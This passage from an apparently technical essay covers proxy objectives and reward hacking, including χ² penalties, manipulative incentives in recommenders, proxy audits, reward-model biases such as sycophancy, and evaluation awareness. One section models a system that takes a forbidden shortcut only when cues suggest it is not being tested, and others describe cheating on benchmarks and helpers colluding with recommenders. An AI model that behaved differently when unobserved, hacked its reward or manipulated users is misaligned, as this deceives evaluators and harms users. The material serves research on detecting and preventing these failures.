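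where the gains are relative to the base policy and each σ is a standard deviation under the base policy. The reasoning is that one can split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a leftover part uncorrelated with it. A policy can raise the leftover part only by changing how often different situations occur, and χ² limits how much it can gain that way. To make the right-hand side large, one should maximise

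J(π, R̃) − λ√χ², with λ = σ_R̃ · √(1 − r²)

We can compute the penalty for the step-count system from how often each combination of activity and count occurs. With a tracker accuracy of 0.8, r is about 0.57 and λ is 0.4. Users are inactive but have high counts on 6% of days under the base policy and 50% under shaking, so shaking incurs a heavy penalty.

| Policy | Probability of high activity | Penalised score, accuracy 0.8 | Penalised score, accuracy 0.95 |
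|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy (plan on half the days) | 0.7 | 0.62 | 0.68 |
| Plan every day | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Shake every day | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.13 |

The penalty makes shaking the worst choice with either tracker. With the less accurate one, it also stops the system from giving the plan every day, and no mixture of the options scores higher than the base policy. With the more accurate tracker, giving the plan every day scores higher than the base policy. Under the best mixture, the system still shakes the tracker on about 4% of days, but activity is high 88% of the time.

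Laidlaw and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem can rule out reward hacking without guaranteeing any improvement. If training pushes the lower bound above zero, the true reward must have risen. Otherwise, the designer can keep the base policy.

The gains in their experiments are larger than the toy example suggests. The table gives the true reward for four of their environments, where higher is better. The "usual penalty" is the one commonly used when training language models on human preferences. It limits how much the policy's choice of action in each situation differs from the base policy's, as measured by KL divergence.

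| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic control | Blood glucose (thousands) | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| Proxy, usual penalty | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| Proxy, χ² penalty | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Without a penalty, optimizing the proxy led to reward hacking in every task. The blood glucose task shows why it matters whether the penalty compares actions or outcomes. Its proxy prioritizes saving money on insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin at each step chooses almost the same actions as the base policy, but over time it pushes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. For a language model that gives a single response, the action and outcome distributions are effectively the same,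 so only the change from KL to χ² matters, and the improvement is small.

These figures use the best penalty strength for each method. A designer who can't measure the true reward can't pick the strength that way, although the χ² penalty on outcomes also performed well over a wider range of strengths. In the language-model task, the "true" reward was a larger model of human preferences. The researchers didn't train on it directly because they found that enough optimisation could hack it too.

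Another approach is to repair the proxy instead of restraining the agent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses essentially the same definition of hacking and proves that its repaired reward isn't hackable in that sense, so a policy optimal for that reward does at least as well as the reference policy.

### People who adapt to a proxy

The agent that influences the proxy may be a person being assessed. Suppose an insurer pays users 1 for a high step count, and users have the same three options as the system did. If the effort of the exercise plan reduces a user's payoff by 0.1, and the trouble and risk of shaking the tracker reduce it by 0.4, the net payoff is 0.64 for the plan, 0.6 for shaking, and 0.5 for doing nothing, so the user exercises. If shaking reduces the payoff by only 0.3, it nets 0.7 and the user shakes the tracker.

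Miller, Milli and Hardt (2019), in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, use this difference to separate improvement from gaming. For a decision rule f and a target Y, they define

I(f) = E[Y after people adapt to f] − E[Y]

and say that f encourages improvement if I(f) is positive and gaming otherwise. In the insurance example it is 0.4 when users exercise and 0 when they shake.

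Their main example is a software company that screens applicants by their contributions to open-source projects. Skilled programmers may contribute more, or contributing may make people more skilled. The company's data could look the same either way, but rewarding contributions produces better programmers only if contributing makes people more skilled.

A rule can encourage improvement even if it doesn't rely on causes of the target. The insurer's step count doesn't cause activity, yet some users respond to it by exercising. Miller and colleagues prove the same point with a model in which X causes the target Y, and Y causes Z. A rule based on Z alone leads people to raise X, and so Y, when changing X and Z together takes less effort than changing Z alone. Predicting whether a rule will encourage improvement therefore requires knowing how much effort each change takes, as well as which variables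 cause which.

They also show that reliably designing rules that encourage improvement requires learning about causes. Suppose a procedure could always find such a rule if one existed, given data and how hard each variable is for people to change. To learn which way an arrow between two variables points, we could specify that people can easily change the first but can't directly change anything else, then ask for a rule that improves the second. The procedure would succeed only if the arrow ran from the first to the second. Repeating this for every connected pair would give the direction of every arrow, which observational data alone generally can't do. The proof assumes that people can always improve a variable by changing one of its direct causes. Good incentives are still possible because experiments can reveal the causes, but correlations alone aren't enough to design them reliably.

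"Gaming" here describes an effect on the target and isn't a moral judgment. Miller and colleagues cite work arguing that people can have legitimate reasons to exert control over a rule used to judge them.

Tests of AI systems face the same problem, because a benchmark score is a proxy for ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's time horizon. A model with a one-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person an hour. In a June 2026 post on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR put the horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counted as failure and at over 270 hours if it counted as success. METR didn't consider the figures robust, but the more than twentyfold gap means that the score depended mostly on how the evaluators treated cheating.

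### Clicks and the user's opinions

A content recommender that earns its reward for clicks uses them as a proxy for what interests the user. The posts it selects influence the user's opinions, and those opinions influence what the user clicks:

posts → user's opinions → clicks

Everitt and colleagues' 2021 paper shows that this path allows an instrumental control incentive on the opinions that the recommender's posts influence. For example, a more emotional user may be easier to predict, which gives the recommender a reason to show posts that provoke strong emotions. The user's original opinions would also be valuable to control, but the recommender has no such incentive on them because it can't change the past. Ward, Everitt and colleagues add that the incentive to control opinions exists even in a single interaction, because people read a post before deciding whether to like it. They leave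 open whether current recommenders manipulate anyone.

The following example illustrates what a remedy has to do. Suppose a user clicks on 50% of the posts in an informative feed, which doesn't change their opinions. In their current state, they would click on only 40% of the posts in a provocative feed, but that feed makes them angry, and once angry they click on 70%. A recommender rewarded for clicks therefore chooses the provocative feed.

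Helping the person who gives feedback makes manipulation harder but doesn't remove the incentive for it. Under scalable oversight, a helper system advises the person on what feedback to give. Ward and colleagues point out that the recommender's behaviour still influences the feedback through both the person and the helper, so the recommender has an incentive to deceive both. The helper might also collude with the recommender. Letting the person inspect the recommender's internal computations has a similar weakness, because training on the resulting feedback can reward computations that look innocent.

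### Removing the incentive

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of actual ones, using predictions from a separately trained model of the user. The recommender's posts then no longer influence its reward through the user's opinions. It still has an incentive to get high predicted clicks, so it still delivers content that suits the user. In the example, the informative feed now scores higher, 0.5 to 0.4.

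This depends on what the predictor has learned. If its training data come from users whom the provocative feed has already angered, it will predict 0.7 for that feed, which in practice restores the original incentive. Everitt and colleagues propose training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw that post on its own.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, generalise the idea. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs are. Let Z be the delicate part and ā a default action. The agent scores each action a by the utility it would bring if Z had developed as it would have under ā:

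score(a) = E[U(a, Z_ā)]

The action's effect on Z then contributes nothing to the score, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on Z. In the step-count system, the shaking motion is delicate and doing nothing is the default. The exercise plan scores 0.74 because it raises the count through activity. Shaking scores 0.5 because the calculation assumes that the tracker lay still. The system now chooses the plan, although its reward still depends on the count.

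An agent trained this way may still change Z by accident. If calm users clicked on 55% of posts in the provocative feed, slightly more than in the informative one, the recommender would choose the provocative feed for that reason and the user would still get angry. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require Z to be stable, meaning that unintended effects on it are unlikely to be bad. They compare this to a puzzle box, which opens easily under the right pressure but not through random fumbling. They suggest that political beliefs might be stable, but regard proving stability as an open problem. Ward and colleagues note that path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers, which can form without any incentive to create them.

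Ward and colleagues object to penalising the agent for changing the user's opinions, because this gives it a reason to stop people from developing new interests. A path-specific objective gives it no reason to influence opinions in either direction.

The calculation also requires knowing what Z would have been if the agent had taken the default action but the rest of the world had responded to its actual action. Farquhar and colleagues point out that experiments can't in general determine such effects beyond a single time step, so designers have to rely on a causal model. For the tracker, that model must distinguish counts caused by exercise from counts caused by shaking, but the company could have penalised shaking directly if it had thought of it. The method is more useful where nobody can say which outcomes are good, as with people's opinions.

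Farquhar and colleagues relate their framework to earlier work on reward tampering by Uesato and colleagues, who proposed decoupled approval. The agent draws two actions independently from its policy, carries out one, and asks a supervisor to rate the other. If the action it carries out corrupts the supervisor's rating, the inflated score goes to the other action, so corrupting ratings gives an action no systematic advantage. The supervisor must be able to judge an action that hasn't been carried out, which is easier for an exercise plan than for a long series of decisions with unforeseen consequences.

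A question-answering system can influence its reward by making its own answers come true. Suppose a company has a 30% chance of going bankrupt this week, but a public prediction of bankruptcy would scare off investors and raise the chance to 95%. A system rewarded for accuracy does best to predict bankruptcy. Everitt and colleagues' 2019 paper analyses a proposal by Stuart Armstrong, the counterfactual oracle, which randomly decides whether people will read each answer. The system is rewarded for accuracy if nobody reads the answer, and gets a reward of 0 otherwise. It therefore can't increase its reward by influencing people with its answers.

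The system then predicts that the company will survive, since that prediction is right 70% of the time if nobody reads it. But people do read some of the system's predictions, and those also describe what would happen if nobody read them. A traffic forecast made this way may be wrong, because drivers will use it to choose their routes.

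## Testing which variable a trained system uses

An incentive analysis describes optimal policies in a given diagram, but a trained system may rely on an observation that is useless for its objective or fail to use one that would help.

Datta and colleagues found useless observations in decision trees, which classify a person through a series of conditions. The software that built the trees left in unnecessary conditions, some of which added an association with a sensitive attribute without making the tree more accurate.

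The opposite error can occur with the tracker that reports activity in reverse half the time. If activity A, the step count S and the firmware state F are each coded as +1 or −1, then A = F · S. An optimal recommender that sees both F and S multiplies them and is always right. A linear model can only add them with weights, and since neither is correlated with activity on its own, the best weights are zero. Which proxy a system uses therefore depends partly on how it learns. Tschantz points out that if a noisy copy of such a product is also available, a linear model may use the copy as its proxy, while a more flexible model could compute the product exactly.

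### Changing one input

Suppose a recommender receives the step count and the app's distance estimate, which copies the count with probability 0.9, but follows only the count. An auditor who sorts past days by distance will find a high recommendation on 90% of the long-distance days and 10% of the others, so distance seems to determine the recommendation. But if the auditor edits the distance in a record and leaves the count alone, the recommendation never changes.

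Sorting the records (conditioning) and editing one (intervening) are guaranteed to give the same answer only when the auditor fixes all the inputs, as Tschantz explains.

Editing a record also differs from shaking the tracker. If another recommender ignores the count and uses the distance estimate, editing only the count in its records won't change its recommendations, but shaking the tracker will, because the app computes the distance from the count. An auditor who wants to know what happens to users should therefore let the other inputs change with the count.

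If a system is randomized, comparing the probabilities of its outputs can fail to show that it uses an input. Suppose a system tosses a fair coin for each user. On heads it recommends a high intake only to people with red shoes, and on tails only to everyone else. Each person has a 50% chance of a high recommendation whatever their shoes. But if the coin's result is held fixed, changing someone's shoes always reverses the recommendation. Tschantz suggests that comparing probabilities suits concerns about fairness between groups, and that holding the randomness fixed suits concerns about fairness to individuals.

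Changing one input at a time can also miss redundant proxies. If a recommender follows the majority of three displays that always agree, editing any one of them leaves the recommendation unchanged, but editing two changes it. These edits create combinations that never occurred in training, so they show what this particular system does, not what its training rewarded.

### Searching the model's intermediate steps

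A model may combine several innocent inputs into a proxy that no test of a single input would find. The procedure that Datta and colleagues built to find (ε, δ)-proxy use therefore examines every part of the program:

1. Take a part of the program, such as one branch of a decision tree, and measure its association with the sensitive attribute and its influence on the output.
2. If both figures exceed their thresholds, show the part to a person, who judges whether the use is appropriate.
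3. If it isn't, replace the part, or something close to it in the program, with a constant. Choose the replacement that costs the least accuracy, and repeat until no inappropriate use remains.

The search provably finds every individual part of the program that exceeds the thresholds, and the repair provably finishes. The search can still miss many weak proxies that matter only in combination. It also requires access to the program, representative data that include the sensitive attribute, and a company that isn't trying to evade the audit.

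In one test, which used census data on about 48,000 adults, Datta and colleagues trained a decision tree to predict whether someone had a high income, without giving it marital status. They searched the tree for proxies and found that it used relationship status, which was almost the same information. When they removed that feature and retrained, the new tree contained another proxy, which combined being 31 or younger, being of one particular sex, and having a capital loss of at most 1,882.50. Removing all three features could have made the model much less accurate. Their repair procedure instead replaced the parts of the tree that acted as proxies and left most of it unchanged.

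Deleting a feature from a trained model and retraining without it are different tests. Tschantz notes that deletion shows the effect of the existing model's use of the feature, while retraining shows what difference the feature makes to the learning algorithm, which can substitute other features for it.

The searches also found proxies that need human judgment. A model of contraceptive use in Indonesia relied on education, which was associated with religion. A model of school grades used weekly study time, which was associated with drinking. Datta and colleagues considered the use of study time appropriate because it is clearly relevant to grades. In their companion paper, they note that American law doesn't treat voluntary attributes such as hairstyle as proxies, even when these are highly correlated with race.

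To check the procedure against a known answer, the researchers inserted a tree that predicted drinking at random places in the tree that predicted grades. The search found it every time. The share of predictions changed by the repair was proportional to the inserted proxy's influence, so removing minor proxies changed few predictions.

### Proxies spread across a linear model

A linear model adds up weighted inputs, and any group of them could act as a proxy, so the number of parts to check grows exponentially. Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson (2018), in *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models*, replace the list of parts with an optimisation problem. For a model Ŷ = β₁X₁ + … + βₙXₙ, they define a component as

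P = α₁β₁X₁ + … + αₙβₙXₙ, with every αᵢ between 0 and 1

and measure its association with the sensitive attribute Z by the squared correlation and its influence by Var(P) / Var(Ŷ). The search looks for the most influential component whose association exceeds a threshold.

The fractions αᵢ matter because inputs can partly cancel. Suppose X₁ = Z + N and X₂ = −2N, where N is noise independent of Z with the same variance, and the model is Ŷ = X₁ + X₂. X₁ and Ŷ each have an association of 0.5 with Z, and X₂ has none. But X₁ + 0.5X₂ equals Z exactly, and its influence is 0.5.

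Yeom and colleagues applied the search to the Strategic Subject List, a model that Chicago's police used to estimate a person's risk of involvement in a shooting. They had no access to the model, so they trained a linear imitation on its eight inputs and published scores. The imitation explained about 80% of the variation in the scores. In data on 290,085 people, they found only weak proxies for race. The highest influence was 0.88 among components with an association with race of at least 0.01, but it fell to 0.11 when the minimum association was 0.03 and to zero when it was 0.07. Much of the proxy use came from one input, gang membership. These results are reassuring about the imitation, but the real model could use race-related information in the 20% of variation that the imitation didn't explain.

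A model trained to predict violent crime rates in 1,994 American communities contained much stronger proxies. The sensitive attribute was the difference between the percentages of Black and white residents. Its association was 0.48 with the actual crime rate and 0.65 with the predictions. One component, which combined 58 of the 90 inputs, had an association of about 0.85 with the sensitive attribute and an influence of 0.34 on the predictions. No single input had an association above 0.73 with the attribute. Another component could vary 14.5 times as much as the predictions because other inputs cancelled most of its variation.

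A neural network has no short list of conditions or terms to search, so researchers often train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict a variable from the network's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the variable. To show that the network uses this information, researchers also have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

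### When a search accuses almost everything

Tschantz warns that an auditor with enough freedom can go "proxy fishing" and accuse many features that have little general association with the attribute. There are several measures of association to choose from, and many populations to compute them in. A rich dataset also contains so many subgroups that some will show an association by luck. If an auditor tests an unrelated feature in 20 separate subgroups and accepts results that chance would produce 5% of the time, the probability of at least one false accusation is

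1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

Checking which features a system uses may not narrow the list of possible proxies, since some learning algorithms give at least a little weight to every feature. Tschantz suggests that auditors focus on features with the strongest associations and largest effects, or on those that meet further conditions for proxy use.

In the crime data, which cover 1,994 communities, the best combination of 90 inputs unrelated to race would reach a squared correlation of about 90/1,993, or 0.045, by chance alone. The limits on the αᵢ lower this figure somewhat. Yeom and colleagues advise against thresholds much above 0.05, which leaves little margin over chance in a dataset this small. The component with an association of 0.85 is far above what chance could produce. A fresh sample would eliminate most accidental proxies, but not the weak, real associations that almost any two social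 variables have.

### Length, format and agreement as proxies for quality

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which of two responses people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. If people tend to choose longer responses because these are more thorough, the reward model may learn to reward length itself, which makes reward hacking more likely.

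Comparing the average scores of long and short responses doesn't reveal whether this has happened, because the responses differ in other ways too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) have a language model rewrite each response to change one attribute. The rewriter also changes other things, such as typing errors, so they have it rewrite the result to reverse the change, then compare the two rewritten versions.

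Suppose a reward model ignores whether a film review is positive but deducts 1 point for typing errors, which occur in 60% of negative reviews and 20% of positive ones. Half the reviews are positive, and the rewriter always corrects the errors. The three methods then give:

| Comparison | Apparent effect of a positive tone |
|---|---|
| Positive reviews with negative reviews | 0.4 |
| Each review with its rewrite | 0.2 |
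| Each rewrite with the rewrite of that rewrite | 0 |

Reber and colleagues prove that the double rewrite gives the correct average effect under two assumptions. The rewriter's side effects must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the attribute. The method would be biased, for example, if the rewriter made negative reviews longer than positive ones.

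Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user). They created 100 pairs of responses for each cue and asked three people to judge each pair. They then compared the majority's choices with those of four reward models and three general-purpose language models acting as judges.

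The models chose the list-formatted version in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version in 60.1%. But lists produced the least disagreement between the reward models and people, about 15%, because people also preferred lists. A large effect therefore doesn't show that a model relies on a cue too much. On jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with the majority more than half the time. The language models acting as judges chose the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, while people chose it about 50% of the time.

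The training data may explain part of this. When only one of two responses used list formatting, the people labelling the data chose the one with lists 65.5% of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4%. Across the five cues in the test pairs, a cue's presence correlated on average at +0.36 with the reward model's choice and −0.12 with people's choices. The reward models had apparently learned strong preferences from modest regularities in their training data.

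To correct this, Bharadwaj and colleagues took rejected responses that didn't contain a cue, added it, and retrained the reward models to keep ranking them below the chosen ones. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on a general test of reward models barely changed. The results differed by cue:

| Cue | Change in disagreement with people (percentage points) |
|---|---|
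| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

The last two, sycophancy and lists, got worse because the reward models had not been overvaluing them. Before retraining, the models chose sycophantic responses less often than people did, and lists about equally often. Every added example paired the cue with a losing response, so the retraining taught the models to penalise the cue rather than ignore it.

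*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) describes training pairs meant to teach a model to ignore cues such as bullet points. Each pair consists of two answers to one question, attached to an unrelated question and labeled a tie. The label is meant to teach the model not to score an answer higher for its bullet points when its content is irrelevant.

Another approach separates the information that should affect the score from the information that shouldn't. In *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026), a reward model built this way gave nearly the same average score to mathematical answers of different lengths, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across the length groups. The test compared existing answers without rewriting them, so another property that varies with length could have offset an effect of length.

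### Inferring whether it is a test

A language model usually can't directly observe whether it is in a test or in ordinary use, but it may be able to infer this from cues such as an artificial-sounding scenario. We can use value of information to determine when the model would have a reason to make this inference.

Suppose a system can either follow the rules, which earns 0, or take a forbidden shortcut. The shortcut earns 1 in ordinary use but loses 3 in a test, where evaluators catch it. Half of all situations are tests, and a cue correctly identifies whether a situation is a test with probability 0.8.

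| The system observes | Best expected utility |
|---|---|
| nothing | 0 |
| the cue | 0.1 |
| whether it is a test | 0.5 |
| both | 0.5 |

The system always follows the rules when it has no information, but with the cue it takes the shortcut whenever the situation looks like ordinary use. The cue passes the substitution test as a proxy for whether the situation is a test. Evaluators would see the shortcut in 20% of tests, but the system would take it in 80% of ordinary cases.

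More realistic tests can remove this incentive without removing the cue entirely. If the cue's accuracy falls below 0.75, the shortcut is no longer worth the risk, so the cue has no value. The cue also has no value for a system whose best action is the same in both situations. Such a system might still recognise tests, so the ability to recognise them doesn't show an incentive to do so.

Researchers often measure evaluation awareness by how often a model's written reasoning mentions that it may be in a test. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), Bharadwaj and Kirk (2026) tracked these remarks through the training of OLMo-3, an openly released model. The remarks were negligible throughout pretraining, became much more common after the model learned from example responses, and declined after training on preferences between responses. They rose again during reinforcement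 learning on tasks with checkable answers. Aranguri and Bloom (2026) had found that extending only the reinforcement learning stage roughly doubled the frequency of the remarks.

The evidence on whether awareness of being tested changes a model's behaviour is mixed. Aranguri and Bloom found that models behaved more safely when they mentioned a test, and that the awareness itself caused one model, Kimi K2.5, to refuse more often on a safety benchmark. Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) compared responses with and without such mentions, and also inserted text into the models' reasoning. They found that the mentions had only a limited causal effect on how several open models behaved on benchmarks.

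Inserting a remark changes what the model writes, which may differ from what it has inferred. If an internal estimate influences both the remark and the behaviour, changing the remark might not affect the behaviour, even though the estimate does. Consistent with this, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* also reports that models fine-tuned on invented documents about how evaluations work scored as safer on safety benchmarks without mentioning a test. Counting remarks can therefore miss a change in behaviour that depends on recognising tests.

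### What behaviour can't reveal

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much a system's behaviour in tested situations reveals about its behaviour in new ones. They assume that the system acts as if it maximises expected utility in an internal causal model, and that this model correctly predicts the effects of each decision in the training environment. An observer sees the decisions, their circumstances and their outcomes, but not the internal model.

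In their example, a medical system chooses between treatments 0 and 1. Among the 40% of patients whose blood pressure was naturally at a certain level, treatment 1 always worked and treatment 0 worked half the time. The system now treats patients whose blood pressure a second drug has fixed at that level. Bellot and colleagues give two internal models that fit all the training data but differ about these patients:

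| Internal model | Success with treatment 0 | Success with treatment 1 | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2 | 0.8 | Treatment 1 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.4 | Treatment 0 |

The models can differ because patients who reach that blood pressure naturally may respond differently from those who reach it with a drug. An observer who doesn't know which model the system has can't predict its choice.

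Sometimes the data do rule out a decision. Let q be the proportion of training patients at the relevant blood pressure, and let a and b be the success rates of the better and worse treatments among them. When the treatment doesn't affect blood pressure and the system observes nothing else about the patient, the theorem reduces to the condition

q · (a − b) > 1 − q.

The right-hand side is the proportion of patients whom nobody has observed at that blood pressure. In the worst case, the better treatment would fail for all of these patients and the worse one would succeed for all of them. With success rates of 1 and 0.5, an observer can rule out treatment 0 only if q is above two thirds.

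The same reasoning applies to a system that recognises tests. If evaluators almost never see it behave as it would in ordinary use, q is close to 0 and the condition fails. Monitoring the system in ordinary use would help, but more tests of the same kind would not.

Bellot and colleagues prove that if a system learns that part of its environment has changed, and an observer doesn't know how the system interprets the change, no amount of training data lets the observer rule out any decision. They also show that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether a decision is counterfactually fair according to the system's internal model, because there is always a model that fits the data and implies perfect fairness, while others that fit imply large unfairness. Observing the system in more environments, or knowing part of the causal structure, can narrow the possibilities.

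These results assume that the observer knows the system's objective. If the system has instead learned a proxy objective, and the observer knows nothing about how closely it matches the intended one, behaviour in training places no limit on what the system will prefer elsewhere. In the medical example, suppose that when treatment succeeds by the intended measure, it also succeeds by the system's own measure at least 90% of the time. The system's expected advantage from treatment 1 over treatment 0 could then be as low as −0.64, compared with −0.4 if the observer knew its objective and −1 if the observer knew nothing about the proxy.
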